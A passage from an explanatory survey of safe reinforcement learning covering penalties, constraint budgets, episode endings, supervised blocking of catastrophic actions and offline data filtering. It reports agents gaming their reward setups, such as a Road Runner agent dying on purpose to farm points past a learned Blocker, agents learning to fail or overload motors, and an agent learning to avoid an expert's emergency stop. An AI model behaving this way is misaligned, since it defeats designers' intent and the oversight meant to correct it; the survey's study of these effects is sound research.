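An agent can't measure *D* and *C* without trying every policy, so the practical algorithm uses a shortcut. It keeps track of the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far and uses the gap as the penalty. If the estimates range from −3 to 8, the penalty is 11. This effectively assumes that *C* is 1. In a random world, however, accidental failures push the lowest estimate down, so the penalty grows. In a small grid with lava, agents did learn larger penalties when their actions went wrong more often. (Another method, intrinsic fear, learns an estimate of danger and subtracts that instead, as a later section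 describes.)

In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach goals among hazards, and any collision ended the episode. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared their Minmax penalty with a standard algorithm and two constraint methods whose cost limit was zero. Over ten runs, the other methods earned more reward but collided often, while the Minmax penalty greatly reduced the failure rate.

Their proof covers only failures that end the episode. When they let the robot drive on through hazards and applied the penalty at every unsafe step, it still committed fewer violations than the alternatives but struggled to earn reward. One would expect this if the robot can be penalized many times when the formula accounts for only one penalty.

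### Budgets and moving prices

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set a limit on failures and leaves the algorithm to find the penalty. For example, *SafeExplorer* (2026) gives its constrained baselines a cost of 1 for each fall and a limit of 0.05, which is roughly one fall in 20 episodes. The multiple of the cost that the algorithm subtracts from the reward is called the multiplier, λ. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a widely used toolkit, gives the standard update:

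new λ = max(0, λ + η × (*average cost* − *limit*)).

Here η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. With a limit of 25, an average cost of 35 and η = 0.01, λ rises by 0.1 at each update. If the average cost drops to 20, λ falls by 0.05 at each update until it reaches zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a "learned price of constraint violation".

The penalty weight, or Lagrange multiplier, tends to overshoot. It keeps rising until violations fall back under the limit, by which time it may be too high. The agent becomes overcautious, the weight falls, and the violations return. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduced these swings by making the weight also respond to how far violations currently exceed the limit and how quickly they are changing. *Augmented Lagrangian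 Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a separate multiplier for each state, so the weight can be high beside a cliff and low in an open field.

These methods do not always keep an agent within its budget. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks. It compares a carefully chosen fixed multiplier with the standard update and with Stooke and colleagues' version, and none was consistently best. In a task where a robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards, the cost limit was 10. The standard update ended with an average cost of 9.1, and Stooke and colleagues' version with 27.5.

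### What an agent learns from a budget

As in the toy problem, a budget leaves an agent indifferent to violations below the limit. With a limit of 25 and an average cost of 5, the penalty per violation drops towards zero, so another violation barely affects the agent's penalized reward. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which the penalty stays at zero until the average cost passes the limit. By contrast, a fixed penalty applies to every failure, including the first.

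A fixed penalty can't reproduce this attitude. At a hazard of 10%, the budget in the toy problem led the agent to play risky on a tenth of its steps. With a fixed penalty, the agent always plays risky if the penalty is below 5 and never does if it is above 5. At exactly 5 it has no preference, so it might play risky on any fraction of its steps. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to show that penalties alone are a poor fit when the designer is willing to allow some failures.

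A limit on average cost can also allow dangerous steps. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* that low-cost steps can offset a very high-cost one. Suppose the limit is 0.5 per step and an agent's costs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1. The average is about 0.33, which is within the limit, although the last step's cost is twice what the designer allows. Xiong and colleagues instead add up only the amount by which each step exceeds the limit, so the low-cost steps can't offset the last one.

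The same thing can happen across episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs during training for a simulated car that has to reach goals among hazards. With no constraint, the average cost was 19.9, and the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 68. Stooke and colleagues' method lowered the average to 13.7, but the worst 1% had costs of at least 83.

### Endings, fixed penalties and budgets compared

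*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) tests all three approaches on language-model agents, whose training is covered in a separate section below. The agents had to complete office-style tasks by writing code, or navigate a text-based grid, within a stated budget of steps, words or calls to other software. Exceeding the budget counted as failure, and the agents saw how much of it was left at every turn.

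The researchers trained two sizes of model in eight experiments. For each budget, they measured how often an agent solved the task within the budget and compared that rate with the best method's. The table shows five of the ten methods.

| What happens when the agent overspends | Average gap to the best method (percentage points) | Cases within 2 points of the best |
|---|---|---|
| The run stops | 7.6 | 20.5% |
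| The run continues but scores 0 | 3.3 | 39.8% |
| The run continues but scores −1 | 6.0 | 26.0% |
| The run continues, with a learned price for overspending | 7.5 | 26.0% |
| As above, plus a charge for the amount overspent | 2.9 | 38.8% |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison, because they differ only in whether training includes what an agent does after it overspends. The agent gets no reward in either case. If another attempt at the same task succeeded within budget, the update makes all the overspending agent's actions less likely, including those after it overspent. Lamb and colleagues conclude that these runs are worth keeping, although stopping them saves computing time.

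The table doesn't show that budgets beat fixed penalties in general. A learned penalty did about as badly as stopping the run until the researchers also penalized the size of the overspend. They used one random seed per setting, so small differences may be noise. An agent that overspends can still finish its task, but one that deletes the wrong files may not be able to.

### When the reward outgrows the penalty

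A large enough reward outweighs any fixed penalty. If the reward for the risky action in the toy problem is 12 instead of 1.5, it exceeds the reward for the safe action by 11, so an agent facing a penalty of 10 takes the risky action even if failure is certain. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) built this incentive into a navigation task in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*. Their simulated robot can drive straight through some obstacles, and it may get more reward by taking that shortcut.

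The relative size of a penalty matters even when the task stays the same. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) reports that subtracting five times the cost from a simulated runner's reward made the runner safer. When the researchers moved the same penalty from the reward to the learning algorithm's loss, violations went up. They suspect that the other terms in the loss were larger than the penalty.

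Constraint methods address the objection by raising the penalty for as long as the agent exceeds its budget. With a hazard of 10% and a risky reward of 12, the penalty climbs to 110 per failure, where the risky action is no longer worth taking. If the reward is larger, the penalty rises further. But it starts rising only after violations have occurred, so the agent has to fail during training. Some designers also cap the penalty. Lamb and colleagues capped their learned penalty so that solving a task over budget never scored worse than failing it within budget. Once a penalty reaches its cap, it is fixed, and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

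Marchesini and colleagues prefer a more informative penalty. When the robot is in a risky area, their method samples similar situations and penalizes the robot in proportion to how often it would choose the dangerous action in them. This lets the robot learn where obstacles are with fewer collisions. They report that it entered fewer unsafe states than robots trained with the constraint methods they tested.

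### When the penalty makes an agent freeze

Massiani and colleagues' proof assumes that the agent can avoid failure completely and that training finds the best policy. Under those assumptions, larger penalties seem to do no harm, so a designer could choose an enormous one.

Suppose an agent can reach a goal worth 10 only by accepting a 1% risk of failure. If the penalty for failure is above 1,000, the agent does better by staying put. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to do harm in worlds like this, where no policy is perfectly safe. Very large penalties can also disrupt training when a safe policy exists. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) warns that they can cause numerical instability and worse performance, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that they slowed learning in the lava grid.

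Spoor and colleagues found that a strict limit can greatly reduce the return. In the goal-reaching task, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 cut the return under the standard update from 22.8 to 6.6. In a button-pressing task, the return fell from 5.6 to 0.5, so the robot was hardly doing the task. Part of this loss may be unavoidable, since a robot that has to keep clear of hazards can't always take the quickest route.

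Lamb and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They scored agents −1 for going over budget, even if the task was solved, and 0 for giving up within budget. Agents trained this way generally kept to their budgets best, but their average gap to the best method was nearly twice that of agents that scored 0 for overspending. The researchers suggest that the penalty may have made the agents hesitate near the limit.

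An ending can have the same effect without any explicit penalty. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could press an emergency stop while an agent was working. The researchers set the extra fine-tuning reward to zero, so the ending was the only new signal. The agent learned to avoid being stopped, but its success rate at the original task collapsed. The researchers therefore treated the expert's stops as truncations.

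## The case for keeping failures out of the training data

An agent can only learn from an ending or a penalty after it has failed, usually many times. Some failures are too serious to allow even once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the examples of a medical system, which can't try arbitrary treatments on patients, and a network controller, which can't overload a working network to find a better route. Collecting examples of failure can also do harm. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) mentions teaching a system to avoid hateful speech by first collecting hateful speech.

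Supporters of the unobserved treatment argue that the agent doesn't need examples of failure, because it will avoid dangerous situations if it stays close to experience that turned out safely. A designer can try to keep failures out of the data by preventing them while the agent trains, or by removing them from a record of past behaviour before the agent learns from it.

### Blocking catastrophic actions in Atari

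In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used the HIRL scheme mentioned earlier to test prevention on three Atari games. A person watched a new agent play a slowed-down game for four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chose an action the person considered catastrophic, the person sent a safe action to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. They set its threshold low to avoid missing catastrophic actions, even if that meant blocking some harmless ones.

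This scheme prevents the catastrophe, but the agent still learns that attempting it was a mistake. The scheme therefore combines prevention with the penalized treatment.

Saunders and colleagues had to invent the catastrophes, since an Atari character's death does no real harm. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Changing the agent's action at the last moment is enough to avoid each catastrophe, so the supervisor didn't need to be good at the game.

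Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while supervised agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder, because an agent can score more by dying at the right moment. It then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker had probably been trained on too few examples like this, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and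 trained the Blocker again. The new version cut deaths to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without supervision.

The researchers also trained agents that received the penalty but could carry out the catastrophic action. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in an episode, yet these agents never completely stopped entering the forbidden zone. They seem to have forgotten what they had learned. As an agent gets better at avoiding a catastrophe, it has fewer recent examples of one, and further updates can overwrite the earlier learning. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts ended when the researchers turned off learning and made the agent always choose its preferred action. A penalty may therefore keep working only if the agent occasionally fails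 during training, whereas a Blocker can stay in place permanently.

### The cost of a human supervisor

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

*time per observation* × *observations per catastrophic attempt* × *catastrophic attempts needed*.

In Pong, human supervision took a little over four hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples). It was this short because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. An agent that has learned to avoid them makes only about one attempt in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples from it would take about 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, the researchers expected supervision to take at least a year.

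The agent can avoid every catastrophe only if the Blocker has enough examples of attempted catastrophes. The supervisor also has to recognize the danger in time, which rules out tasks that are too fast for a person to follow.

### Letting a recovery controller take over

*SafeExplorer* replaces the human supervisor with a second controller, trained in advance to stand and stabilize. The designer defines a safe region around the robot's upright pose, based on its height and tilt. When the robot leaves that region, the second controller takes over until the robot is back inside. The region starts small and grows during training, so the agent gets more freedom.

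The takeover complicates learning. PPO, the standard underlying algorithm, makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. It treats every action in the record as the agent's own, including any the recovery controller took.

A common correction weights each step by how likely the agent was to choose the action, divided by how likely the other controller was to choose it. But this recovery controller always picks the same action in a given state, and the actions are continuous, so it has no probability density to divide by.

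*SafeExplorer* instead leaves the controller's steps out of the update but still counts their consequences. Say the agent leans too far at step 10, the controller acts from step 11 to step 15, and the agent resumes at step 16. The update adjusts the agent's choices at step 10 and from step 16 onward. If the robot instead falls at step 15, the loss still counts against the choice at step 10. The researchers prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of how changing the agent would change the total reward earned by the agent and the controller together. This holds because changing the agent doesn't change how the controller behaves in a given state.

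As with the racing car, an agent that recovers successfully loses a little reward, because it earns none from the task while recovering. If the recovery fails, the episode ends and the agent receives a terminal penalty.

The last part of the method trains the agent to imitate only the controller's successful recoveries. This selection matters most when the controller is unreliable. The controller for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, completed only 70% to 91% of its recoveries in one test. The full method reached the target reward in all ten training runs, while no version without this selective imitation reached it in more than two of ten.

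The table gives the average number of falls per full training run in three simulated tasks: Ant, a version of HalfCheetah that can fall, and a Unitree Go1 robot. The last column also counts falls from training the recovery controller, all assigned to a single run.

| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with *SafeExplorer* | Reduction | Reduction including recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21.3-fold |
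| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The agent earned at least as much reward as PPO on all three. But for Ant and Go1, most of the reduction disappears once you count the controller's own falls. This matters a lot if every fall happens on real hardware, but not much if the controller learned in simulation or if many later agents reuse it.

On HalfCheetah, correcting the update without other changes gave the lowest reward of any version tested. The gains appeared when the researchers also improved the value estimates during recovery and added the selective imitation.

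A bad recovery controller can be worse than none. Some weak controllers for a two-legged walker led to about three times as many falls as PPO and kept the agent from learning its task. The researchers recommend testing how often a controller prevents a fall before using it in training.

An agent might also come to depend on being rescued. When the researchers switched off Ant's recovery controller after training, the agent still earned a high reward and fell 90 times in the evaluation, compared with 939 for PPO. On Go1, the agent's reward dropped without the controller. *SafeExplorer* treats the controller as a permanent part of the robot, so the safety record is for the agent and controller together.

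Other prevention systems also need failure data. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) describes a system that predicts and avoids failures while robots learn to handle objects. The researchers trained its predictive model on between 20,000 and 200,000 recorded sequences that contained failures. The agent avoids most failures while learning the task only because the designer has already collected examples of them elsewhere.

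### Staying inside the data

Filtering applies to recorded behaviour, as in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed data set and doesn't act in the environment during training. The main risk is that the agent will choose an action that isn't in the data, because its estimate of that action's value is little more than a guess. A later section covers the related practice of masking a language-model agent's failed rollouts.

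Offline algorithms often deal with this through pessimism, lowering the estimated value of actions that are rare or absent in the data or otherwise keeping the agent close to the data. Li and colleagues show that this gives the agent a "survival instinct", a long-term preference for staying where it has data.

To state their result, let *c* be 1 for any combination of state and action that never occurs in the data, and 0 for any that does. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm comes close to solving this problem:

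maximize the expected total reward, subject to the expected total of *c* being 0.

Leaving failures out of the training data sets up a constrained MDP with a budget of zero, without an explicit constraint in the algorithm. If the data contain only safe states, and some policy can stay within them indefinitely, the agent will rarely enter an unsafe state. The chance that it leaves the states in the data shrinks as the data set grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic.

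The proof also shows that the agent will perform well with any reward labels, even wrong ones, if every policy that stays inside the data performs well. Li and colleagues say such data have a positive bias.

### The lava grid

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where an agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. Their data set has 500 episodes. The agent takes the best route to the key in 100 of them and walks into the same patch of lava in the other 400.

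Episodes in which the agent reaches the lava end there, while those in which it reaches the key continue to step 20 because the agent can stay at the key. The data therefore have a length bias, since the longer episodes are the better ones.

The learning algorithm works backwards from step 20. If the data contain no action for a state at a given step, it assigns that state a value lower than any return the agent could get. Suppose every reward in the data is replaced by zero and this pessimistic value is −1. The data contain no action for the state after touching the lava, so that state is worth −1. The key route has a recorded action at every step, so it is worth 0. Where the routes divide, the agent turns towards the key, although no reward in the data favours that route.

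The agent found the best route and scored 0.92 whether the rewards were the true ones, all zeros, random numbers or the true ones reversed. Reversing the rewards makes touching lava worth +1, so the pessimistic value has to be low enough to outweigh that. An agent that copied the most common action in each state walked into the lava and scored −1.19.

Truncating an episode normally preserves the last state's value, but a pessimistic learner assumes the worst possible outcome after the cut.

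The same effect appears in larger tasks. In one standard data set, collected from a moderately skilled Hopper, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length, and the average score is 44. ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, scored 85 after training on the true rewards, 94 on zeros and 92 on reversed rewards. HalfCheetah's standard data have no length bias because every episode lasts 1,000 steps. On a mixture of medium and expert HalfCheetah data, ATAC scored 92 with the true rewards but 41 with reversed ones.

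### Recording a fall or removing it

Li and colleagues point out that recording a fall as terminal adds an absorbing, unsafe state to the data. An agent that prefers to stay inside its data can then do so by falling over. They removed the falls from the data for Hopper and a two-legged walker before training with wrong rewards.

To isolate the effect of this removal, they trained agents on the true rewards with the falls either kept as endings or removed. The table shows the average number of steps the agents stayed up, out of a maximum of 1,000. "Random" data come from a Hopper acting at random, and "expert" data from a near-optimal one. PSPI is another pessimistic algorithm, while IQL is a popular algorithm without explicit pessimism.

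| Data and algorithm | Falls kept as endings | Falls removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper random, ATAC | 79 | 567 |
| Hopper random, PSPI | 99 | 517 |
| Hopper medium, ATAC | 808 | 840 |
| Hopper expert, ATAC | 999 | 1,000 |
| Hopper random, IQL | 109 | 15 |
| Hopper expert, IQL | 993 | 238 |

The results on random data fit the idea that a pessimistic agent can treat a recorded fall as a safe option. A Hopper acting at random falls after about 22 steps, so the data contain many falls and few long episodes. When the falls are removed from the data, a pessimistic agent has to look for ways to keep going. ATAC stayed up about seven times as long without them, although its results varied a lot between training runs.

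Li and colleagues give the refuge idea as their reason for removing falls, but do not use it to explain each row of the table. They describe ATAC and PSPI as performing similarly with and without the falls, which is true for most of the data sets but clearly not for the random Hopper data.

Removing falls seriously harmed IQL's performance. Li and colleagues suggest that its learning may have become unstable. Like many algorithms, IQL takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of its own value estimates. Terminal states have a known value of zero, but without them, every estimate depends on other estimates. The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that an agent with too little pessimism has no reason to avoid falls that are missing from its data.

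### When safe data are not enough

Li and colleagues also tested filtering on 16 data sets from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks in which robots have to avoid hazards. They deleted every step that had a safety cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. ATAC met the safety limit on nine of the tasks. Specialized safety algorithms trained on the full data met it on seven, even when the best one was chosen for each task.

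Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, got a much less favourable result. They removed the unsafe data from 17 Safety Gymnasium tasks and trained six existing methods on the rest. No method was safe on more than three tasks, and two of the methods were safe on none.

Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of "safe". Li and colleagues allowed a total cost of about 34 per episode, while Xue and colleagues allowed 10. ATAC's lowest cost on any task was about 17, so it would have exceeded the stricter limit on all of them. Xue and colleagues' experiment shows that removing unsafe data is a poor safety method with many of the algorithms people use, but it doesn't directly contradict the theorem because they didn't test ATAC or PSPI.

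They attribute the failures to states that are "safe-yet-infeasible". Suppose an operator stops a robot just before it hits a wall. The last recorded state is safe because the robot hasn't touched anything, but the robot is moving too fast to avoid a crash without the operator. In Massiani and colleagues' terms, that state is already outside the viability kernel. A method that treats every recorded state as equally safe will let the agent drive into it.

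In principle, strong pessimism would deal with this, because the record stops there just as it stops at the lava. Xue and colleagues took a different approach and gave the learner information about failure from elsewhere. Their method, PROCO, has four steps:

1. A language model turns a written description of the safety rule into code that labels states as safe or unsafe. It deliberately labels some states near the danger as unsafe too. The researchers check the code against 100 real unsafe examples.
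2. A second model learns from the safe data how the robot moves.
3. Starting from recorded states, this model simulates short continuations with some random variation. The method keeps the ones that end in a violation.
4. The learner uses these imagined violations to work out which recorded states lead unavoidably to danger.

Adding PROCO made the best existing method safe on 15 of the 17 tasks, up from none, and cut its average cost per episode from 107 to 6. Its average reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 is the best episode in the data. Saunders and colleagues anticipated this kind of approach when they noted that chemists know to avoid certain substances even if nobody has ever been exposed to them. PROCO depends on a model being able to predict a crash after seeing only safe driving, an assumption questioned in a later section.

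Filtering is also harder when outcomes depend on chance. In the toy problem, the agent accepted any hazard once the designer had removed the failures. Pessimism wouldn't change that, because the risky action still appears in the remaining steps. Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the results of each action appear in the data at their true frequencies. A designer could preserve evidence of the risk by keeping the step on which the failure happens and deleting only what follows, as in the lava data. The agent would then see that the risky action sometimes leads to a state after which the data contain no further steps.

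The survival instinct can also preserve unwanted behaviour. If the people in a data set consistently treated one group worse than another, a pessimistic agent will tend to do the same, and Li and colleagues warn that relabelling the rewards may not correct this.

Mixing failures freely with other data can still teach an agent the wrong actions, because many offline methods partly copy the behaviour they learn from. This is probably why PROCO's safety violations rose moderately when Xue and colleagues gave it more real unsafe data. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) warns that treating successes and collisions alike can make a robot either too cautious or more likely to behave unsafely. Its method keeps the collisions separate from the successes and uses them to mark places to avoid.

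*OSIL* (2026) tests how the number of undesirable episodes affects an imitation learning method that uses them to infer what is unsafe. As the researchers reduced the set from 50 episodes to 5 in one navigation task, the method's performance gradually declined, and competing methods also had more difficulty learning safe behaviour.

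## Does an episode-ending failure make an agent cautious or reckless?

Ending the episode at a failure makes an agent cautious if the expected total reward from continuing is above zero, and reckless if it is below zero, because the agent receives no reward after the episode ends. In the toy problem, the rest of the episode was worth about 100, so failing meant losing that reward. But many designers use mostly negative rewards, such as penalties for energy use, delay or distance from a target, and an agent trained this way stops receiving those penalties when it fails.

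### The toy problem with negative rewards

Suppose the safe action now costs 1 per step and the risky action costs 1.5. As before, the risky action causes a failure with probability *p*, a failure ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. Always playing safe is worth −100. Always playing risky is worth

*V* = −1.5 / (1 − 0.99(1 − *p*)).

| Hazard of the risky action | Value with positive rewards (safe = 100) | Value with negative rewards (safe = −100) |
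|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150: play risky | −150: play safe |
| 0.1% | 136: play risky | −136: play safe |
| 1% | 75: play safe | −75: play risky |
| 100% | 1.5: play safe | −1.5: play risky |

The two actions are equally good at a hazard of about 0.5%, as they were with positive rewards. But the agent now takes the risky action only when the hazard is higher than that. It does best when failure is certain, because it then receives only one penalty, of 1.5.

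To get the general formula, let the safe action pay *r* per step and the risky action *k* times as much, with *k* above 1. The two are equally good when

*r* / (1 − γ) = *kr* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

The *r* cancels, which leaves

*p* = (*k* − 1)(1 − γ) / γ.

The threshold is therefore the same for positive and negative rewards, but an agent with positive rewards takes the risk when the hazard is below the threshold, and an agent with negative rewards takes it when the hazard is above. With *k* = 1.5, the threshold falls from 5.6% to 0.05% as the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.999, as calculated earlier. A higher discount factor thus makes an agent with positive rewards more cautious, but it makes an agent with negative rewards seek out failure at lower hazards.

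The formula also gives the largest single loss such an agent will accept to end the episode. At a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold reaches 100% when *k* is 100, so an agent that loses 1 per step will accept a loss of up to 100 if that ends the episode immediately.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a similar result for AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. They define the agent's death as the point after which it receives no more observations, and show that this is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with zero reward. A version of AIXI that knows its environment perfectly avoids any action that leads to certain death if rewards are never negative, but takes such an action whenever it can if rewards are always negative. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is enough to reverse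 its behaviour.

Adding 1 to every reward made the agent in the original toy problem more cautious, and subtracting enough from every reward removes its caution entirely. For example, subtracting 2 from both rewards leaves −1 for the safe action and −0.5 for the risky one, so the agent takes the risky action whatever the hazard.

### Agents that learned to fail quickly

Kobayashi tested this on a simulated double pendulum that an agent has to keep upright. The agent normally earns up to 10 points per step, and the episode ends when the pendulum falls. Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward, trained new agents and scored them on the original scale. With both algorithms tested, the average score dropped from several thousand to about 36, roughly what an agent earns in four steps.

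Falling over quickly is the optimal policy if every reward is negative and the ending is worth zero, so the algorithms solved the problem as the designer had set it. Kobayashi nevertheless describes the falling as a failure to learn the optimal policy.

The same thing happened with Kobayashi's hanging robot, whose reward was always negative. Episodes ended when a motor overloaded, and when the learner assigned that ending a value of zero, it learned to overload the motors as quickly as possible.

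Even a signal meant to keep an agent alive can have this effect. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that receives a negative reward in situations resembling danger. One version of this fear signal was always slightly below zero, so it penalized the agent for every step it stayed alive and made ending the game the best option. In addition, setting a low threshold for fear kept the agent safer, but it found the goal less often.

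### Survival bias and termination bias in imitation learning

In imitation learning, the sign of the reward often depends on a formula that the designer chose for other reasons. A popular method called GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell an expert's actions from the agent's. Its output, *D*, is the estimated probability that an action came from the expert. Two reward formulas are common, and both increase with *D*. The first, −log(1 − *D*), is always positive, and the second, log(*D*), is always negative. Ending the episode is worth zero under both, so the first formula favors continuing the episode and the second favors ending it.

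*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) describes survival bias, where an agent prolongs the episode to collect more positive rewards, and termination bias, where an agent ends the episode early to avoid negative ones.

To see how strong survival bias can be, suppose a perfect discriminator gives a reward of *R* for every expert action and zero for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and receive *R*, or it can alternate forever between a wrong action and an expert action, receiving *R* on every second step. The discounted total from alternating is γ*R* / (1 − γ²), or about 50*R* at a discount factor of 0.99. Finishing is better only if the discount factor is below 0.618, far lower than the values researchers normally use.

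A single detour can also increase an agent's total reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes an expert who moves from one state to a second and then to the goal. If the agent goes back to the first state once before finishing, it receives a total reward of about 1.06, compared with 0.77 for copying the expert exactly (using base-10 logarithms).

Survival bias can also look like skill. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated hopper with a discriminator that always returned 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward and the agent had no information about the expert. Because falling ended the episode, this constant reward was enough to teach the agent to stay up. It reached about a third of the expert's score, more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

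The same positive reward formula failed in tasks with a goal. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm 600 human demonstrations of reaching for a block or pushing it. With the positive reward and no correction for episode endings, the arm completely failed to learn the task.

### Learning what an ending is worth

Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by learning the absorbing state's reward from the demonstrations. They add a marker to each state that shows whether the episode has ended, and the discriminator scores the absorbing state like any other. The absorbing state earns a high reward if experts usually reach an ending and a low one if they usually keep going. The value of finishing is then the last reward plus all the later rewards from the absorbing state. If the learned reward is 0.5 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, those later rewards add 49.5. With this correction,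 the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

Every kind of ending leads to the same absorbing state. Jena and colleagues point out that an agent may therefore be unable to tell an ending at the goal from an ending in lava. If the expert always finishes at the goal, the absorbing state earns a high reward, and the agent can also reach it by touching lava.

They tested this in five small grid worlds. In two, the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal, which is in an open room in one world and behind a locked door in the other. In the third, the episode ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as a success. In the fourth, it ends when the agent opens the blue door, which it should do only after opening the red one. In the last, it ends when the agent reaches the goal or the lava. The table shows how often agents succeeded in 60 test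 runs.

| Reward | Open room | Locked door | Four doors | Red, then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Same negative reward every step, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the ending | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Positive or negative | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

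With four doors, the agent that learned a reward for the ending did about as well as one that opened doors at random. But Jena and colleagues had adapted Kostrikov and colleagues' method to a different kind of learning algorithm, so the original might do better.

The third row shows termination bias on its own. An agent that acts only to end the episode will always solve the open room, because reaching the goal is the only way to end it there. When there are four doors, it goes to the nearest one, whatever its colour.

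The last row uses log(*D*) − log(1 − *D*), which is positive for actions the discriminator classifies as probably the expert's and negative for the rest. Jena and colleagues show that with a perfect discriminator, neither looping nor stopping early can beat copying the expert. But Kostrikov and colleagues warn that early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes a clumsy agent from the expert, so nearly all the rewards are negative and the agent may learn to end the episode. They were concerned with tasks where the agent has to stay upright, while Jena and colleagues tested only tasks with a goal, so the formula's success in the grids doesn't show that it is safe for a walking robot.

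### Testing for the bias

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tasks designed to detect these biases. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or go to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second, so the agent should prolong the episode in the first and end it as soon as it can in the second. An algorithm that always prolongs episodes, or always cuts them short, will do well on one task and badly on the other.

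Freire and colleagues tested three public versions of GAIL using demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two versions matched the expert when rewards were positive but did worse than random when rewards were negative. The third did the opposite. Researchers using GAIL could therefore get an agent that prolongs the episode or one that rushes to end it, depending on which version they used.

An algorithm that learns rewards from comparisons between short clips of behaviour was even less predictable. The version tested compared clips of equal length and ignored whether a clip led to the episode ending early. Every clip in these tasks had the same total reward, so the comparisons contained no information and the agent kept its random initial reward function. Some runs matched the expert and others did no better than chance.

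### Making failure worth less than continuing

If a designer wants to keep negative rewards, the simplest correction is to penalize the failure that ends the episode. Traue, Book and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control*, describe simulated motors whose reward ranges from −1, when a motor is far from its target, to 0. An episode ends when the motor exceeds a safety limit. To stop the agent from doing this deliberately, they offer a penalty of −1/(1 − γ), the discounted total of receiving the worst reward forever. At a discount factor of 0.99, that is −100. In the negative toy problem, the worst reward is −1.5, so the corresponding penalty is −150 and failing is never worthwhile.

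Traue and colleagues say that failure needs no penalty if rewards are positive, since zero is then the worst outcome. But removing the incentive to fail doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop failing. The researchers trained ten agents to control a motor's speed, with the reward shifted upwards to avoid negative values. The agents exceeded the motor's limits about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. The researchers suggest that this is because the best control runs the motor close to its limits, where the random variation added for exploration can easily push it over.

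Kobayashi's correction doesn't require the designer to know the range of rewards. The learner keeps its estimate for the state after the failure and subtracts an extra amount, which depends on two gaps:

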